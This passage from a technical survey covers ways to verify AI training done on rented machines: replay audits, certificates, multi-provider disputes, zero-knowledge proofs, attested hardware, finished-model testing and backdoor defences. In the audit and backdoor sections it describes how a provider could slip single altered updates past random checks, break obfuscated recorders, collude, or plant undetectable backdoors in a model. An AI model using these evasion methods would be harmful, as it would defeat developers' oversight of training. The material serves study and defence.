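Centring works perfectly when the cause is coarse numbers but poorly when it is outdated weights. Li and colleagues' method treats the two causes separately and updates the generator when the ratios become too uneven. It reached about the same accuracy as the last row and stayed slightly closer to the up-to-date run. This result comes from one small model on one task, but it suggests that a developer should find out which cause dominates before choosing a correction.

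The ideal correction can also be too unstable to use. In a trained mixture-of-experts model, Yu and colleagues calculated that using the exact ratio made the theoretical limit on the gradient's error more than 20 times larger than using no correction, because the programs assigned very different probabilities to a few tokens. They propose capping the correction at $1 + \lambda(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability the trainer assigns to the token. With $\lambda = 1$, the cap is 1.1 for a token with a probability of 90% and 1.9 for one with a probability of 10%. This gave the best average results of the methods they compared on three models. But when $p$ is close to 1, the cap can become tighter than the precision to which the probabilities are rounded when stored. Without a fix for this, the average score fell from 34.8 to 29.0.

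A simpler remedy is to use more precise numbers. In *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16*, Qi, Liu and colleagues (2025) switched from BF16 to FP16, another 16-bit format. FP16 covers a narrower range but is eight times as precise, so the next number after 1 is about 1.001. The change takes a few lines of code, and they report more stable training with several algorithms and types of model. Very small gradients can round to zero in this narrower range, so programs multiply the loss by a large factor and divide the gradients by it afterwards. FP16 makes the two programs much more likely to agree, but unlike VeXact, it doesn't guarantee that they will.

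Removing the mismatch has another advantage over correcting for it. As Qi and colleagues point out, training improves the trainer's version of the model, but users receive responses from a generator. A theorem about the trained model may therefore describe $p$, while users get $q$. Even if the two programs never differ by more than 0.0001 in the probability of any set of next tokens, the probability of any kind of 1,000-token response can differ by up to $1{,}000 \times 0.0001$, or 10 percentage points. A guarantee that limits harmful responses to 1% under $p$ would then limit them only to 11% under $q$.

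The developer in the delegated run can measure the difference from an ordinary log. The generator records the probability of each token it chooses, together with the version of the weights it used. The trainer recalculates these probabilities with the same weights. Qi and colleagues estimate that the extra calculation adds about 25% to the cost of training, so the developer may prefer to run it on a random sample of the 200,000 episodes. The sample should include long responses and normal batch sizes, since a test on one short prompt at a time could miss the conditions that cause the largest differences.

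## Checking computation done on other people's machines

A developer who rents machines sees only the files that come back. The provider may have skipped updates to save money, changed the settings or trained the model on extra data. To rule this out, someone has to show that the provider produced the delivered weights from the agreed starting weights, using only the agreed data and update rule.

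The developer can fix most of the training inputs in advance with cryptographic hashes. A hash function turns a file of any size into a short number, and in practice nobody can find a second file with the same number. A Merkle tree covers many files at once by hashing each file, then repeatedly hashing the results in pairs until a single number, the root, remains. Anyone can later prove that a particular file belongs to a tree of 10,000 files by supplying 14 other hashes.

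The random seed must also be fixed in advance, because it determines the order of the data and the wording of sampled responses. A provider who chooses the seed can faithfully train the model many times and deliver whichever result it prefers. As when a developer selects between its own runs, a 1% chance of a bad model per run becomes a 63% chance of at least one in 100 runs. The developer can prevent this by choosing the seed itself or using a public source of randomness.

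There are four main ways to check the run itself. A checker can repeat parts of it from a saved record, or several providers can do the same job and settle any disagreement. The provider can also prove cryptographically that the arithmetic was done correctly, or run the program on a chip that signs a statement of what it ran.

### Repeating part of the run

Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021), in *Proof-of-Learning*, proposed that the trainer keep a record from which others can recreate the run. It contains weights saved at intervals, the data used in each interval, signatures of that data, and settings such as the optimizer and loss. A checker loads one saved set of weights, repeats the recorded training and compares the result with the next saved set. *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* (2023) restates the condition for a valid record:

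$$d(\theta_{i+1},\, g(\theta_i, x_i)) \le \epsilon$$

Here $g(\theta_i, x_i)$ is the result of repeating the training from the saved weights $\theta_i$ on the data $x_i$, and $d$ measures the distance between two sets of weights. The tolerance $\epsilon$ can't be zero, because different chips round differently.

That tolerance is a weakness because, in a record with 100 intervals, the result of each interval may differ from the honest result by up to $\epsilon$. If all these differences point in the same direction, they can add up to $100\epsilon$, and later training may enlarge them further. *SEDULity* (Cao, Doger and Ulukus, 2025) reports that researchers later produced records that passed the check with much less computation than honest training. In further work, researchers concluded that a robust version would require a better understanding of deep learning.

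The original method checked the intervals in which the weights changed most, which a cheating provider can anticipate. Later versions pick intervals at random. Suppose the developer in the delegated run replays each of the 10,000 updates with a probability of 1% and can recognise any wrong result. If the provider altered $k$ updates, the chance of catching at least one is $1 - 0.99^k$:

| Altered updates | Chance of catching at least one |
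|---|---|
| 1 | 1% |
| 100 | 63% |
| 300 | 95% |
| 500 | 99.3% |

These odds are good for catching a provider who saves money by skipping 5% of the updates, but poor for catching sabotage, which may need only one altered update. Nothing limits what an invalid update can contain, so a provider could record a whole session of undeclared training as a single update. Every later update would then be valid, because it would be computed correctly from the altered weights. An unusually large change would stand out, but a small change can also be harmful.

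A clean audit is therefore weak evidence against a single alteration. If the developer initially put the chance that the provider had altered one update at 2%, a clean replay of 1% of the run lowers it only to 1.98%. Catching a single altered update with 95% probability requires replaying 9,500 of the 10,000 updates. Random replay also can't establish the very low error rates that the bound for rare deviations requires. As with sampled episodes, 100 correct results are still consistent with an error rate of about 3%, while the error budget allowed one in a million.

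The developer is more likely to catch an alteration if it always checks certain updates, such as the last few, because no training follows them that could gradually remove the alteration. A provider who knows this will alter a different update, so the developer needs these fixed checks in addition to the random ones.

The chance of catching altered updates also depends on how the developer groups updates for replay. Replaying a single update requires the weights and optimizer state from just before it. For a model with 8 billion 32-bit weights and an optimizer state twice that size, these take up 96 gigabytes, so saving them before every update would require almost a petabyte. Saving them before every hundredth update requires under 10 terabytes, but the developer then has to replay updates in blocks of 100. Replaying one random block takes as much computation as replaying 100 separate updates.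 If the provider altered one update in every block, replaying any block is certain to catch it. If the provider altered all 100 updates in a single block, replaying one random block has a 1% chance of catching it, compared with 63% for replaying 100 separate random updates.

All these odds assume the provider gets only one attempt. If it can quietly abandon a run that fails the audit and start again, it needs fewer than three attempts on average to get 100 altered updates through.

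### Training Witnesses

Liu and Sharma's system reduces the storage by keeping only fingerprints and replaying the selected updates while training is still going on. A recording program on the trainer's machine adds one record to a certificate for each update, in five steps:

1. It stores fingerprints of the weights, the optimizer state and the batch of data before the update.
2. The machine carries out the update, and the program stores fingerprints of the new weights and optimizer state.
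3. The program computes a pseudorandom number from these fingerprints, the earlier records and a one-time number for the run. This number selects about 1% of updates for replay, so the trainer has to commit to each result before finding out whether the program will check it.
4. If the program selects the update, it runs the declared update code again from the old state. It compares the fingerprint of the weights, the whole optimizer state and one randomly chosen weight.
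5. It signs the record, links it to the previous one and replaces the signing key, so that nobody can rewrite earlier records unnoticed.

The program also stores a fingerprint of every checkpoint the trainer releases, so the recipient can check the delivered file against it. An aborted run counts as a rejection, which prevents repeated attempts.

The update code must be small and self-contained, because otherwise someone could hide a training set inside it and the record of the data would show nothing unusual. Liu and Sharma therefore export the compiled computation from the training framework, measure its size and use this sealed version for the replays.

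The certificate also contains fingerprints of short passages of the training text, so a verifier can check whether a given passage, such as a question from a published test, was in the data. These fingerprints match only exact sequences of tokens, so the verifier would miss a paraphrase of the question.

Hashing billions of weights after every update would be slow, so the system first reduces them to a sketch. It multiplies each row of a weight matrix by a few fixed random directions and hashes the results. For example, if a row has four weights and its sketch is half their sum, adding 0.1 to one weight changes the sketch by 0.05, but subtracting 0.1 from another weight as well cancels that change. In general, if the sketch keeps $l$ numbers per row, a change that leaves the sketch the same must alter at least $l+1$ weights in every row it touches.

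Liu and Sharma prove two properties, completeness and soundness. Completeness means a faithful run always passes, as long as the delivered weights appear in the record. Soundness limits the chance that a run with invalid updates passes. If an alteration shows up in the sketch or the optimizer state, it has a 99% chance of surviving each update, which gives the odds in the table above.

The theorem must also cover alterations that the sketch misses, and here it is much weaker. Only the comparison of one random weight can then reveal the difference, so apart from a negligible cryptographic term,

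$$\Pr[\text{altered update escapes}] \le 1 - p_{\text{check}}\,\frac{G}{|\Theta|}$$

where $p_{\text{check}}$ is the share of updates replayed, $|\Theta|$ is the total number of weights, and $G$ is the smallest number of weights that such an alteration can change. Suppose a model has 2 billion weights in rows of 2,000, and the sketch keeps 20 numbers per row. An alteration to a single row might then change only 21 weights, and the proven chance of catching it is about 1 in 10 billion. If the alteration touches every row, the chance is about 1 in 10,000. Even 300 such updates would then have only about a 3% proven chance of detection, compared with 95% in the table.

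The experiments went better than this worst case. Liu and Sharma tried to change the behaviour of a 100-million-parameter model using only alterations that the sketch should miss, and the sketch still detected every altered model they report. When they added, removed or replaced training sequences throughout a run, the detection rate closely matched the simple odds. However, a cleverer attack might succeed, and changes throughout a run are much easier to catch than a single altered update.

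For a model with 2.02 billion parameters trained on two GPUs, the method increased training time by at most 19% and memory use by at most 11%. A verifier can check the certificate on one processor core without storing all of it at once.

Liu and Sharma keep the overhead low by assuming that the trainer can't alter the recording program or extract its secrets. This is a strong assumption because the trainer controls the machine on which the program runs, including its memory and storage. In the theoretical version, a cryptographic proof shows that the program ran correctly. The practical version relies on obfuscation, which scrambles the program to make altering it or extracting its secrets difficult, and Liu and Sharma describe some of their safeguards as best-effort. The assumption seems reasonable for a public leaderboard of research models, which is how they first use the system. A commercial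 provider with a strong motive might break the obfuscation and sign a certificate for a run that never took place.

The certificate for the delegated run covers the updates, and the episodes enter each update as part of the batch. It can therefore show that the provider trained the model on particular episodes with particular rewards. It can show that the model generated those episodes and that the reward code produced those rewards only if the developer includes both steps in the declared computation.

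### Disputes between providers

If two parties run the same training and get identical weights, the result is probably right. If the weights differ, someone has to find out who made the mistake without repeating the whole run.

*Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) describes a method for a client who suspects a problem with a delivered model and asks an auditor to repeat the training. The trainer and the auditor each build a Merkle tree from the weights they saved during training and compare the roots. If the roots differ, they compare hashes further down the tree, halving the disputed stretch each time, until they find the first update on which they disagree. For a run of 10,000 updates, 14 comparisons are enough. A judge can then repeat only that update. A trainer who refuses to reveal a hash fails the audit. The procedure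 catches one altered update as reliably as a thousand, but only if the client asks for an audit, and a well-hidden backdoor may give the client no reason to ask.

The comparison works only if honest parties get exactly the same numbers, even on different chips. Srivastava and colleagues have both parties calculate in 64-bit precision and round the intermediate results to 32 bits, which removes most of the differences. Occasionally the two results still fall on opposite sides of a rounding boundary. When rounding to whole numbers, for example, a trainer who calculates 2.4999 gets 2, while an auditor who calculates 2.5001 gets 3. The trainer therefore records which way it rounded results near a boundary, and the auditor rounds them the same way.

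With this method they obtained identical weights on three types of Nvidia GPU. The largest models were an image classifier with 23 million parameters, trained from scratch, and GPT-2 with 117 million, which they fine-tuned. They estimate that proof-of-learning would need more than 140 times as much storage as their method if it compared weights at every step, and would still make some errors.

*Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud et al., 2025) gives the job to several providers from the start and guarantees the correct result if at least one is honest. The developer can act as referee with a much smaller computer. In the delegated run, each provider could first send hashes of 100 saved states. The referee finds the first state on which two providers disagree, and those two repeat the 100 updates before it, hashing the state after each one. This identifies the disputed update, and each of the two recomputes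 only about 1% of the run. They then send hashes for the individual operations within that update, such as a matrix multiplication. The referee repeats only the first operation on which they differ, which takes about a hundredth of the computation needed to run the model.

Arun and colleagues deal with rounding by making every chip add numbers in the same order. This slowed training of a one-billion-parameter Llama model by about 60%. With two providers, training takes about 3.2 times as much total machine time as an ordinary run.

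The guarantee fails if every provider is dishonest. If they collude and return the same altered model, there is no dispute to settle. If they return different wrong models, the procedure still accepts one of them. Providers who independently use the same faulty software will also agree on the wrong result. The developer should therefore choose providers with different owners and, where possible, different software. It must also be willing to give all of them its data.

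Exact agreement takes a lot of computation, so *OVIG* (Su, Yao and colleagues, 2026) allows small differences and estimates how large they can be when training is honest. Before training, someone repeats a short honest stretch on different types of GPU (ten in the paper) and measures how much the gradients differ. These measurements, multiplied by three as a safety margin, set the limits for later audits. After training, a committee replays randomly chosen intervals and rejects the run if the gradients at the end of an interval differ by more than the limits.

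The limits apply to the whole distribution of differences, because a large change to one value may barely affect the overall distance. Suppose a million gradient values each differ by 0.0001 between two honest machines, which gives a Euclidean distance of 0.1. If someone raises one of these differences to 0.01, the distance rises by only 0.5%, but the largest difference becomes 100 times what it was.

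In tests that included Qwen3-4B, a language model with 4 billion parameters, OVIG detected every skipped batch, outdated gradient and unauthorised drop in precision. It also defeated an attacker who knew the limits and tried to change particular predictions without exceeding them. Honest runs failed in at most 1.1% of intervals, and only when the limits came from a different dataset. With a saved state every 2,000 updates, verification added 14.3% to the computation. OVIG relies on an honest majority in the committee and on honest calibration. Su and colleagues claim to catch only deviations that change the gradients enough to exceed the limits, and they do not address attacks on the optimizer state.

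OVIG also uses money to discourage cheating. The provider pays a deposit and loses it if an audit fails. Let $R$ be the payment for the job, $L$ the deposit, $S$ the training cost that cheating saves and $V$ any outside benefit from cheating. If an audit catches a cheat with probability $p$ and wrongly rejects an honest provider with probability $\eta$, honesty pays better when

$$(p - \eta)(R + L) > S + (1-p)\,V$$

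Suppose the developer in the delegated run pays 100,000 dollars, and $\eta$ is 0.5%, the value that Su and colleagues use. A provider who skips half the updates saves perhaps 40,000 dollars. Replaying 1% of the updates is almost certain to catch this, so the provider earns more by being honest, even without a deposit. Suppose instead that someone would pay the provider a million dollars to alter one update. The same audit would catch this only 1% of the time, so the deposit would have to be about 198 million dollars. Deposits are therefore useful against providers who skip work to save money, but not against a well-paid saboteur.

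### Zero-knowledge proofs

A cryptographic proof lets the provider convince the developer that a computation is correct without anyone repeating it. The basic idea is that checking an answer can be much easier than finding it. Suppose a provider claims that two large matrices $A$ and $B$ multiply to give $C$. The developer picks a random vector $r$ and tests whether

$$A(Br) = Cr$$

For matrices with 1,000 rows and columns, this check takes about 3 million multiplications, while calculating $AB$ in the ordinary way takes a billion. In arithmetic modulo a prime near 2 billion, a wrong $C$ has at most about a 1 in 2 billion chance of passing.

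Proofs of training combine many checks of this kind. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) describes the usual components. The provider commits to the weights and all the intermediate values, so that it can't change them after seeing the random challenges. A protocol called sumcheck reduces a claim about a sum with a billion terms to 30 short rounds of questions. For functions that are awkward to express with addition and multiplication, the provider proves that each input-output pair appears in a table fixed in advance. The proof is zero-knowledge, meaning it reveals nothing about the hidden values except that the statement is true.

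Zero-knowledge proofs could resolve a conflict in private training. The privacy guarantee needs unpredictable noise, but anyone who replays an update needs to know the seed that generated it. With a zero-knowledge proof, the provider can show that it added the declared noise without revealing the noise. Xia and colleagues list VeriDP, a system that proves, for each update, that the program clipped every record's gradient and added this noise. For models with up to 11.2 million parameters, VeriDP takes between 0.34 and 8.5 seconds per record on one processor core. An average private batch in the delegated run has 100 comparisons, so proving one update of a reward model that small would take between half a minute and 14 minutes.

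Producing a proof takes far more computation than the training it covers, and reported times vary widely. *zkDL* (2023) claims to be the first zero-knowledge proof of deep-learning training. Liu and Sharma cite its proving time as under a second per update for 10 million parameters. In *zkLLMPoT*, Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026) cite about 15 minutes per update for a 2024 system on the image classifier VGG-11. They considered proofs of every update impractical for large language models and chose to prove facts about the finished model instead.

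The largest models in recent work use low-rank adaptation, in which the developer freezes the original weights and trains a small add-on called an adapter. Xia and colleagues report that *VeriLoRA* (2025) proves one such update correct for models with 3 to 13 billion parameters in 122 to 249 seconds on one GPU, about 1,000 times as long as the update itself. For a 7-billion-parameter model, the proof allocates about 2.9 terabytes of memory in total, which fits on an 80-gigabyte GPU only because the program processes one layer at a time.

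At that speed, one GPU would take two to four weeks to prove the 10,000 updates of the delegated run, if the run trains only an adapter and its updates are as small as those in the tests. That is still a lot of computation, but no longer an absurd amount. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (Akgül, Borg and colleagues, 2025) reports faster proofs, at 16.8 to 31.2 seconds per update on several GPUs, and a final certificate that takes under 0.2 seconds to check. Xia and colleagues note that the paper does not report the size of the model.

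In a reinforcement-learning run, the provider has to prove the generation of the episodes as well as the updates. If each of the 200,000 episodes contains 1,000 tokens, that means proving 200 million tokens. One system in Xia and colleagues' review proves 86 to 174 tokens per minute on a single machine, for models with at most 270 million parameters. At those rates, proving the episodes would take between two and four and a half years. The review also lists a company's claim of 53 tokens per second for a model with 31 billion parameters, which would cut the time to about six weeks, but the claim comes from a blog post that has not been peer-reviewed.

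A developer could reduce the amount of proving work by asking for proofs of only some updates, chosen at random. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) describes two earlier systems that did this. The odds of catching an altered update are then the same as for random replay, so a single altered update would probably go undetected.

Proofs also change what the provider has to compute. They use whole numbers modulo a prime, while ordinary training uses floating-point numbers. Akgül and colleagues therefore switched to fixed-point arithmetic and approximated some functions, and the trained model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, rose by 2–3%. A theorem about the original update rule may need a new error term to cover these approximations. The provider may be able to hide its weights and data, but it can't keep the training procedure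 secret, because the public statement to be proved contains it.

### Attested hardware

Some chips can run a program in a protected area that the machine's owner is not supposed to read or change. The chip signs a statement, called an attestation, that identifies the program, and the developer checks the signature against the manufacturer's keys. Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026), in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, describe an attestation as assurance that an output came from running the stated program on the stated input. Nvidia's H100, a chip common in AI data centres, offers such a protected mode.

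Attested hardware avoids the enormous amount of computation that cryptographic proofs require, although its protected mode slows training somewhat. It is therefore the most practical way to check episode generation and the reward code as well as the updates. Unlike random replay, it also covers every update, so a provider can't rely on a single altered update going unchecked.

To rely on an attestation, the developer has to trust the chip's manufacturer and design. The provider also has physical access to the machine, which can expose secrets that the chip is meant to protect. Srivastava and colleagues point out that a client loses every security guarantee if an attacker extracts the signing key from even one GPU, because the attacker can then forge attestations. An attestation therefore protects better against a careless provider than against one with the skill and motive to attack its own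 hardware.

The table compares the methods on the largest language models tested with each.

| Method | What a pass shows | Whom or what the developer trusts | Cost | Model size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random replay (OVIG) | Sampled intervals match within set limits | A majority of the committee, and the calibration | 14.3% more computation | 4 billion |
| Training Witnesses | The records form an unbroken chain and sampled updates pass the check | The protected program on the trainer's machine | Up to 19% more time and 11% more memory | 2.02 billion |
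| Full repeat by an auditor (Srivastava and colleagues) | The saved states match exactly | The auditor, or a judge if there is a dispute | A second run | 117 million |
| Several providers (Verde) | The final weights are correct | At least one provider | About 3.2 times an ordinary run | 1 billion |
| Zero-knowledge proof (*VeriLoRA*) | Every proved update is correct | The cryptography | About 1,000 times the update | 13 billion, adapter only |
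| Attested hardware | The named program ran | The chip and its manufacturer | Some slowdown | Limited mainly by the chips |

The developer can combine these methods, for example by using attested hardware for the whole run, replaying random updates on its own machines, and asking for proofs of the few steps that matter most to the theorem. An attacker who wanted to alter a single update would still have a good chance of escaping the replay, but would have to break the hardware protection first.

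### Correct execution of a wrong specification

Each of these methods compares the run with what the developer declared, and the declaration may be wrong. Suppose the declared program for private training makes the noise 4,096 times too small, as the code for backpropagation clipping did. A replay will reproduce the mistake, several honest providers will agree on the result, a cryptographic proof of the program's arithmetic will be valid, and an attestation will correctly name the program.

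The developer can catch some of these mistakes by basing the statement to be proved on the theorem rather than on the training code. The theorem requires the program to limit each record's influence to $C$ and to add noise with standard deviation $\sigma C$. If an engineer who hasn't seen the training program writes these conditions into the proof system, the faulty program can't satisfy them. This works only for premises that can be written as equations, which excludes premises such as "the labels reflect what careful people prefer."

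None of these methods therefore detects bad labels. Allen and colleagues give the example of a program that fetches a weather report. A trusted computer can confirm that the report came from the named website, but not that it is raining in New York. Similarly, a fingerprint can confirm that the provider trained on the 100,000 comparisons the contractor delivered, but it can't reveal that an employee reversed 50 of them. Akgül and colleagues make the same point about their own proofs and call verified training "hollow" without credible claims about the data.

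The fingerprints can still help trace the reversed comparisons once somebody discovers them. If the contractor committed to the labels on delivery and the provider committed to each batch, the two records show who had the data when the labels changed. If the reversed labels match the contractor's fingerprint, the provider is not to blame, and the developer has to find out who at the contractor wrote them.

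## Testing the finished model when the run cannot be checked

Sometimes the developer has only the delivered weights, because the provider kept no log of the run or refuses to share it. The weights can't replace the log, since different training data can produce the same weights. For example, if a model has a single weight and each update uses the average gradient of two examples, a pair with gradients of 1 and 3 changes the weight by the same amount as a pair with gradients of 2 and 2. *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (2021) reports that even two datasets with no examples in common can produce arbitrarily similar weights. Because computers store weights with limited precision, these can be identical. The paper concludes that a company can't use weights to prove that it has removed the influence of someone's data from a model, and has to provide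 evidence about the procedure it followed.

Testing a finished model can't establish a guarantee about the training procedure. Differential privacy, for example, compares how likely a training program is to produce each possible model with and without one person's data, and testing one model can't measure those probabilities. But the developer can directly test a claim about the model, such as an error rate below 1%, because its truth doesn't depend on where the weights came from.

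### How much a clean test shows

As with rechecking labels, $n$ independent tests all miss a failure rate of $p$ with probability $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives the highest failure rate that a clean result leaves plausible at 95% confidence:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{\ln 20}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

After 3,000 tests without a failure, the failure rate could still be as high as 0.1%. At that rate, a model that answers a million requests a day would fail 1,000 times a day. To lower the limit to one in a million, the developer needs 3 million tests without a failure.

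The limit applies only to the distribution the tests were drawn from. Suppose the model fails on every question about medicines and on no others, and that such questions make up 0.1% of the test distribution but 10% of requests in use. There is a 5% chance that 3,000 tests include no question about medicines. The developer would then report a limit of 0.1% for a model that fails on 10% of requests in use.

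The tests must also be independent, so 3,000 rewordings of 30 questions may provide little more evidence than 30 tests. The grader must recognise failures, because overlooking half of them doubles the limit to $6/n$. The provider must not know the tests in advance, because it could train the model to pass them.

### Comparing a model with the best available one

Many theorems about learning guarantee that the trained model will be nearly as good as the best one in some class. An error rate alone can't confirm this. A developer can use a few hundred labelled emails to find that a delivered spam filter is wrong about 15% of the time, but a much better filter of the same type might exist. Training one to find out could take as much data as the provider used.

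Goldwasser, Rothblum and colleagues (2020), in *Interactive Proofs for Verifying Machine Learning*, studied whether the provider could prove the filter's quality to a developer who has much less data. Both sides can draw labelled examples from the same distribution. If $L(h)$ is the error rate of a rule $h$ and $L(H)$ is the lowest error rate in the class, $h$ is good enough when

$$L(h) \le \alpha\,L(H) + \varepsilon$$

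The factor $\alpha$ is at least 1, and $\varepsilon$ is a small allowance. The protocol must meet two conditions, each with probability at least $1-\delta$. Completeness means that a developer who deals with an honest provider ends up with a good enough rule. Soundness means that, whatever a dishonest provider does, the developer either rejects the rule or ends up with a good enough one.

For certificates of a training run, these words referred to whether the updates were valid, but here they refer to the quality of the trained model. A provider who trains on skewed data, or whose training stalls at a poor solution, should fail this check even if they can prove that they carried out the training faithfully.

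For example, a spam filter might give each email a score and block it if the score exceeds a cutoff. Suppose the provider shows that 10% of all emails are spam with scores below 0.3, and another 10% are legitimate emails with scores above 0.6. A cutoff of 0.3 or more lets through all of the low-scoring spam, while a lower cutoff blocks all of the high-scoring legitimate emails. Every cutoff is therefore wrong at least 10% of the time, so if the filter has an error rate of 15%, that is at most 1.5 times the lowest any cutoff can achieve. The developer only has to confirm the two 10% figures on a small random sample.

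Goldwasser and colleagues extended this to rules that join $d$ cutoffs, such as a separate cutoff for each of $d$ types of email. The provider must describe low-scoring spam and high-scoring legitimate email for every type. The developer then tests whether the overall pattern of these emails in a sample matches the description, rather than checking each claim separately. This takes about $\sqrt{d}$ examples, compared with about $d$ for learning the rule. With 10,000 cutoffs, that is roughly 100 examples instead of 10,000, ignoring constant and logarithmic factors. The guarantee has $\alpha = 2$, so the delivered rule may have up to twice the lowest possible error rate, plus $\varepsilon$. Without a provider's help, even estimating the lowest error rate takes about $d$ examples.

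The saving in examples depends on the class of rules. Goldwasser and colleagues also constructed a class for which checking a rule with $\alpha = 1$ takes about as many examples as learning it. Their positive results cover classes with a known mathematical structure, and nobody has found such a structure for large neural networks in general.

### Rival experts and public certificates

Even a small sample can be too expensive if finding each correct answer takes a laboratory experiment. In *Refereed Learning*, Canetti, Linder and Wagaman (2026) studied how a developer can choose the better of two models. They reduced the developer's own work to a single check by using two competing experts, at least one of whom is honest.

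Suppose both models predict how proteins interact, and they disagree on only 1 protein in 2,000. Most proteins in a random sample then can't be used to tell which model is better. The developer sends a large sample to both experts. They report each model's predictions and, for some of the proteins on which the models disagree, the results of experiments. Where the reports match, the developer can trust them, because one of the experts is honest. If they differ, the developer checks one disputed value and relies on the report of the expert who got it right.

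The developer might want a model whose error rate is at most 1.1 times that of the better one, plus 0.1 percentage points. Ignoring constant factors, this requires a sample of about 101,000 proteins and experiments on about 101 of them. A stronger version drops the fixed allowance of 0.1 points, so it can distinguish between two models that both make extremely few errors. But the experts may then need computation that grows exponentially with input length, and Canetti and colleagues show that no general method avoids this.

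The method only compares the two models, so both could still be bad. It also requires someone who can settle a dispute. In the delegated run, the correct answer is often what careful people would prefer, and a single expert panel may not be enough to establish that.

Ngo and Kim (2026), in *Publicly-Verifiable Certificates for Statistical Algorithms*, removed the need for a conversation by having the provider publish a certificate once, which anyone can check later with their own data. The method covers training algorithms that use the data only through averages, such as the average gradient at each step. In the simplest version, the certificate is the list of averages the provider computed. A user runs the algorithm with these published values to learn which averages it uses, then checks each value on a fresh sample.

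This needs far less data than training does. A learner that chooses each question after seeing the previous answers can fit accidents of its sample, and the best known methods need about $\sqrt{k}$ examples to answer $k$ questions. The user already knows all the questions, so about $\log k$ examples are enough. Training a model with a million weights for 10,000 updates involves 10 billion questions, each asking for one average, so $\sqrt{k}$ is 100,000 and the natural logarithm of $k$ is about 23. The actual numbers of examples are larger because both also grow with the inverse square of the error allowed in each average.

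The user needs less data than the provider but has to repeat roughly all of the provider's calculations. The certificate in this example contains 10 billion numbers. If the user accepts it, the algorithm's guarantee holds for the model on the user's data, even if the provider trained the model on different data. But an honest provider's certificate may fail if the two sources of data differ.

In the delegated run, the method would suit the reward model better than the main model, because the main model generates new training data as it changes. The developer would also need answers from someone other than the contractor, as with any recheck of the labels.

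### Backdoors and their removal

A backdoor trigger might never come up by chance, so test results averaged over ordinary inputs provide almost no evidence about whether a model has a backdoor. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* has separate theorems for testers who can only submit inputs (black-box access) and testers who can also read the weights (white-box access).

The black-box theorem shows that, if secure digital signatures exist, a malicious provider can backdoor any classifier so that no tester without the secret key can find, in feasible time, even one input on which the altered model differs from the original. Seeing some inputs that trigger the backdoor doesn't help the tester make new ones. The backdoor can also survive further training by the customer.

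The white-box theorem covers only two simple kinds of model, random Fourier features and networks with a single hidden layer of random units. The result for random Fourier features assumes that certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are hard to solve, and the result for the networks assumes that it is hard to find a faint hidden pattern in noisy data. Under these assumptions, even a tester who sees the weights and the training data can't recognise the backdoor. The provider runs the agreed algorithm on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers, so a developer can block this attack by supplying the random seed, if it can verify that the provider used it.

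These results also limit tests for robustness, the property that tiny changes to an input don't change the answer. Even if a training method always produced robust classifiers, a provider could return a different classifier that no efficient test can distinguish from them, even though every input to it has some tiny change that would change the answer.

A developer may still be able to remove a backdoor without finding it. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, developed methods inspired by random self-reducibility, which means that the answer to one question can be worked out from the answers to random ones. Suppose the correct answers follow the rule $f(x+r) = f(x) + f(r)$, in arithmetic modulo a prime, and the model $N$ is right on 99% of inputs. To find the answer for $x$, the developer picks a random $r$ and calculates

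$$N(x+r) - N(r)$$

Taken separately, $x+r$ and $r$ are each completely random, so a trigger in $x$ has no special effect. The result is wrong at most 2% of the time, and the developer can repeat the calculation with other values of $r$ and take the most common answer. This method requires no access to the weights, and the developer never learns whether there was a backdoor. But it works only because the correct answers follow a known rule, and open-ended writing has no obvious equivalent.

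*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* analyses another remedy, which adds random noise to each input before it reaches the model. For this to work, the developer has to know roughly how much a trigger changes an input. An attacker who knows how much noise to expect can design a trigger that makes a larger change.

An attacker who controls only the labels can do less than one who controls the weights. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proved that poisoned labels can't plant a trigger rule that is easy to install but infeasible to reconstruct. If training on labelled examples produces a model that reacts only to triggers, that model is a trigger detector. A defender with the same number of labelled examples can run the same training procedure and get an equally good detector. If the rule is too hard to learn from examples, the attacker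 can't plant it by poisoning labels.

The theorem also covers poisoned preference comparisons. Kaneko tested the prediction on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The attacker's and the defender's success rose together when the secret rule depended on a single position in the input, but neither did better than chance when it depended on a fully random key.

The defender still has to obtain examples of the trigger, and the theorem doesn't cover how to detect a backdoor. In the delegated run, a developer who could already identify enough of the employee's 50 reversed comparisons could reconstruct the rule behind them, but one who suspected nothing would have no examples to work from.

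### Whether any procedure can certify alignment

In a much broader claim, Agarwal (2026), in *On the Formal Limits of Alignment Verification*, argues that no procedure can certify alignment reliably, universally and quickly. Agarwal supposes that a function $A^*$ gives every model an alignment score between 0 and 1, and that a model counts as aligned if it scores at least $1-\delta$. A procedure examines a model and declares it aligned or unaligned. It might have three properties:

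- **Soundness:** every model it certifies is aligned.
- **Generality:** it certifies every aligned model, and its verdict covers all possible inputs.
- **Tractability:** its running time grows no faster than some polynomial in the size of the model.

Agarwal argues that a verification procedure cannot be sound, general and fast all at once. A sound and general procedure has to decide correctly, for every network, whether any input makes that network break the specification. For standard networks and simple linear specifications, this problem is NP-complete, so most computer scientists believe that no fast method solves every case. For idealised language models with unlimited precision or unlimited room for reasoning, no algorithm, however slow, can solve every case.

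Agarwal argues that a sound and fast procedure can't be general. Swapping two units in a network, with all their connections, leaves its function unchanged, so on this argument a sound procedure must give both versions the same verdict, although one may be aligned and the other not. Finally, a general and fast procedure can try only finitely many inputs. Two models might agree on all of them and differ elsewhere, so the procedure will sometimes certify the wrong one.

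The main theorem in the argument about swapped units assumes both that alignment depends only on the function a network computes and that alignment can differ between two networks that compute the same function. No property can satisfy both assumptions, so the theorem as stated applies to nothing. Most of Agarwal's evidence concerns models that behave alike in training but differently elsewhere, like the agents in the maze with red doors, so those models compute different functions. Two networks with the same output for every input will behave identically in any situation, as long as nobody changes their weights.

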